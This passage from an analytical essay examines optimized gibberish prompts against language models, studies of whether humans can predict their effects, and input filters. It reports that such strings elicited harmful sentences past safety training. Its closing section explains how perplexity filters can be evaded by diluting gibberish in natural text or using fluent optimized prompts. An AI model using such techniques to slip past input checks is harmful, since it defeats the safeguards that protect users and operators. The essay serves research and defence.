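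It is easier to defend the more modest claim that models use clues few people have the patience or knowledge to put together. Duan and colleagues add the qualification that a model may treat a garbled passage differently from the natural one when the surrounding text is unrelated. If so, the garbled passages are less stable than ordinary sentences, which people can understand before anyone asks about them.

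### Failure on unfamiliar input

Cherepanova and Zou also describe Babel prompts as out-of-distribution inputs, or inputs unlike the model's training data. On this reading, the model's response is a failure. The model learned little about such strings in training, so a search can find ones that make it behave in ways its makers didn't intend. The prompts' high perplexity fits this account.

Safety training appeared to offer little protection against nonsensical prompts. With Vicuna-7B, the search found prompts that elicited 81 percent of harmful target sentences and 66 percent of Wikipedia sentences. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the models' alignment, their training to behave as people want, may not extend to unfamiliar input. However, the harmful sentences were among the most predictable targets, and predictable text is easier to elicit. A fairer comparison would match harmful and harmless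 sentences for length and predictability.

Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because random strings are just as unfamiliar and the same models typically reply that they make no sense. Even an optimized prompt can get this reaction. When one failed to produce its target, an email that began "Hunter, Per your request", Llama 2 7B responded as if it were a faulty attempt to put an image in an email. Being far from the training data may give a search more options, but it doesn't explain why a successful string produces one particular sentence. The prompts also aren't unfamiliar throughout, since the last token of a gibberish prompt and the first token of its continuation often form an ordinary pair.

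Both readings can be partly true, but they imply different results when people guess the effect of gibberish. People should do no better than chance if it is a private language, but better than chance if it works through ordinary words and associations, at least when they choose from a manageable number of options.

### What people see in a gibberish prompt

The most direct evidence comes from Rakotonirina and three colleagues, who labelled 1,971 tokens as important or unimportant for the continuation. The tokens they labelled important had a median of 2 substitutes that left the output unchanged, compared with 15 for the others. The difference appeared both among tokens that look like language and among numbers, punctuation and code.

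On a sample of about 50 tokens, all four annotators agreed 63 percent of the time, and at least three agreed 90 percent of the time. Coin flips would have produced 12.5 and 62.5 percent. The annotators' judgements were fairly consistent, and they correspond to something the model responds to.

But the annotators could see both the prompt and the model's continuation. Once a reader knows that a text ends with a bird, "feather" is an obvious choice. The annotators were also experts who had designed the study. The result shows that people can partly explain a gibberish prompt after seeing its output, which is much easier than predicting the output.

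To test whether people can predict how a model will respond to a nonsensical prompt, researchers would have to show them the prompt first. Neither the evil-twin studies by Melamed and colleagues nor the work on LM Babel reports doing so. In a simple experiment, researchers could show a twin to two groups, asking one to pick the matching request from several and the other to write the request without any choices. Including shuffled versions of the original requests would show how much the words that survive in the twin help people identify the request.

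### Guessing a machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, recruited 1,800 people online and asked most of them to guess how an image classifier had labelled strange or altered images. Many of the images were generated by an automated search, much like gibberish prompts. One showed a round golden blob that the classifier labelled a bagel.

In the first experiment, participants chose between the classifier's label and a random label from another image. They picked the classifier's label 74 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The other experiments used harder choices or different images:

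| Images and task | Participants above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense patterns, classifier's label or a random one | 98% | 94% |
| Same patterns, classifier's first or second choice | 91% | 71% |
| Same patterns, 48 labels to choose from | 88% | 79% |
| Same patterns and labels, but asked "What is this?" | 90% | 81% |
| Images like television static, eight to choose from | 81% | 100% |
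| Altered handwritten digits | 89% | 73% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 87% | 100% |
| Objects with altered surfaces, shown from three angles | 83% | 78% |

Earlier researchers had described the static-like images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and these results are strong evidence against that. It is harder to tell how closely people and classifiers agree, because a participant could score above chance with very few matches. With 48 labels, chance is about 2 percent, so matching the classifier on two of the 48 images is enough to exceed it. About 26 percent of people guessing at random would match at least two. In the experiment, 88 percent of participants scored above chance, which is far higher, but most participants could still have disagreed with the classifier on most images.

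Another objection is that participants may have matched superficial features, such as choosing "bagel" over "pinwheel" because the blob was orange-yellow. To address this, Zhou and Firestone's second experiment asked people to choose between the classifier's first and second choices. For the blob, the second choice was "pretzel", which has a similar shape and colour to a bagel. People still tended to prefer the first choice, but the share of images with above-chance agreement fell from 94 to 71 percent, so superficial features probably explain part of the original result.

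Zhou and Firestone accept that participants probably didn't recognise most of the images spontaneously and needed some idea of the possible labels. They also doubt that people could decipher images with tiny changes to every pixel, such as a picture of a panda that a classifier labels as a gibbon. They compare the nonsense patterns to a cloud that looks like a dog. A person can say the cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one, but a classifier has to output a label, which doesn't distinguish between the two.

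That comparison applies fairly well to gibberish prompts. A person might say that the star-formation twin looks like a request about stars, yet not treat it as one. The multiple-choice format applies less well, because an image classifier also chooses from a fixed list of labels, whereas a language model writes its answer without one. If people could match twins to requests, that would show that they can see the clues, but not that they read the prompts as the model does.

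### Nonsense that keeps its grammar

Human and model reading are easier to compare on text that researchers damaged themselves than on optimized prompts, because the researchers know what the text originally meant and how they changed it. Lupyan and Yang replaced the content words of passages with invented ones and asked a model to restore the original text. In a more extreme version, they replaced every content word with "BLANK". From little more than the remaining small words and word endings, Gemini 3 Pro worked out that one passage was about federal law overriding state law. It correctly named the state, Massachusetts, but wrote about cigarette packages instead of hearing aids.

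On average, the versions with "BLANK" scored as well as those with invented words, although their scores varied more. This is surprising because invented words show which words are repeated, and "BLANK" doesn't. The measure may be too coarse to detect the effect of losing that information. Lupyan and Yang found that scores between 0.3 and 0.7 don't distinguish a translation with the right gist and wrong details from one with the wrong gist and some correct details. The average score for invented words, 0.59, is within that range.

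People can also draw on grammar in this way, even as young children. Lupyan and Yang describe a 1957 experiment in which children aged three to five saw a picture of hands kneading confetti in a bowl. The children took "sibbing" to mean the action and "a sib" to mean an object. In a later experiment, adults read a children's story once. It was about 600 words long and full of invented words. When asked what "stronk" meant, 38 percent correctly chose "an insect" from a list. None of those who hadn't read the story did, which is below what random guessing would normally give, so they must have found the other options more appealing.

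These adults couldn't look back at the story, while the models could see the whole passage and reason at length. The comparison therefore exaggerates any difference in ability, but the models' translations are still far more detailed than anything people have shown they can produce. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas suggest that models may have learned more complex patterns because they train on far more text than anyone could read, or that they may have learned mostly the same patterns as people and be better at applying them. Nobody has measured how well people could do with more time, practice or payment.

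Context helps models much as it helps people. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas garbled a post by someone wondering whether a kind of Dutch bacon was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 turned it into a question about the seasoning MSG in the United States. When the researchers restored one word, "Netherlands", o3 wrote about Dutch smoked beef from the sandwich-meat shelf, which was nearly right. A person who knew Dutch food might make the same inference, though probably not from text this garbled.

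### Invented languages

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested the reverse case, in which the prompt is ordinary English but the required output is strange. Their prompts described the rules of fictional languages without examples, and they chose rules that often made the correct output unlike the text models train on. A model that only reproduced familiar word patterns should therefore do badly.

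Zimmerman and colleagues tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two settings of Qwen, with 50 outputs from each for every rule. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. Performance varied widely, and familiar patterns still strongly influenced what the models wrote. The team concludes that models can use the meaning of an instruction, but doesn't claim that models understand it as people do.

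This counts against the general idea that models respond only to surface patterns, but it doesn't show that they find meaning in optimized gibberish, where no one has written down a rule for the model to follow. The study's design would still be useful for studying gibberish. Either meaning or familiar word patterns can produce plausible output, so Zimmerman and colleagues chose tasks in which the two lead to different answers. Most gibberish studies select prompts by their output alone, so they can't separate the two.

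### Tolerance or missing structure

Models might handle damaged text because they use grammar and word order when these are intact but can work without them. Or they might never have relied much on that structure, in which case removing it should do little harm.

In *Unnatural Language Inference*, which Duan and colleagues cite, Sinha and colleagues showed that models could still judge the relation between two sentences when the words were out of order. Many of these judgements may only require comparing the words in the two sentences. Natural prompts also still worked after most of their tokens were removed, and training on shuffled instructions did no visible harm.

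On other tasks, removing structure does a lot of harm. Models solved far fewer arithmetic problems when the words were shuffled and mixed with symbols. In Lupyan and Yang's experiments, translations became worse without auxiliary verbs, without punctuation, or without capitals and numerals. A model that made little use of structure couldn't have restored those passages. The evidence therefore fits tolerant reading better, at least for large models, though a model may skip structure when a few words are enough for the task.

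Claims that models rebuild the grammar of garbled text call for more caution. Duan and colleagues based theirs partly on a probe trained on ordinary English to predict sentence trees. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested such probes on sentences with intact grammar but invented words. The invented words should not have affected probes that detect only grammar, but one kind of probe scored an average of 15.4 percentage points lower across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. With the kind Duan and colleagues used, which predicts distances between words, BERT's lead over a simple baseline fell by about half.

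Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that the probes may be at fault, not the models. Either way, a probe can produce a sensible tree partly because it has learned which words usually belong together. For the garbled EcoGardens sentence, the probe may have relied more on words such as "launched" and "initiative" than on any grammar the model had recovered.

People and models also seem to respond differently to parts of words. *Pseudowords as probes*, an October 2026 study, reports that language models show little of the sensitivity to word parts that governs how people process invented words. The image generators that drew birds for "uccoisegeljaros" did respond to word parts, so this difference may not extend to every kind of model.

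Perhaps the clearest difference is that a person who can't understand a message usually stops and asks about it, while a model may carry on even if it can recognise nonsense. *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) describes an informal test in which GPT-5 and human participants wrote grammatical sentences that were as meaningless as possible, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". Raters found the two sets equally meaningless. Lupyan reports that base models, which have no chat training, struggle to write truly meaningless sentences. The ability to separate grammar from meaning on request seems to appear with further training, even on small datasets that contain no examples of the task.

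### Inspecting a prompt

A person reading a prompt may therefore misjudge its effect on a model. The star-formation twin looks broken but works as a request. A readable prompt can also have an effect that its words don't suggest, which is harder to spot. Few people would expect a story about an archivist burning a scroll to raise a model's arithmetic score.

Software can flag some of these prompts by their perplexity. Cherepanova and Zou measured an average log-perplexity of 4.1 nats per token for natural prompts and 11.7 for Babel prompts, with spreads of 1.1 and 0.6. If those spreads are standard deviations between prompts, a cutoff at 8 nats would separate the two groups almost perfectly. It would also flag random strings, most of which are harmless.

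The check is also easy to evade. Putting 20 tokens of gibberish in an otherwise natural 200-token message raises the average only from 4.1 to about 4.9 nats. Checking short stretches of text separately would catch this, but would probably also flag more harmless material, such as serial numbers and code fragments. Prompts from a search that rewards fluency are even harder to catch. The string "think twice and ask if necessary. Yet" could pass as a hurried note, although it came from a search for text that makes a model less agreeable.

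Classifiers that use a model's hidden states, like the probes that Melamed and colleagues trained on evil twins, might catch some prompts that look normal. But they could miss prompts from search methods not covered in their training data. Developers would need to test them on fluent optimized prompts to measure how many they miss, and on unusual but innocent text, such as text in rare languages or with typing errors, to measure how often they raise false alarms.

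Neither kind of check predicts what a flagged prompt will make the model do. The surest way to find out is to run the prompt on the intended model, with the model cut off from anything it could damage, and read the output. The result may still differ in another conversation or with a newer version of the model.
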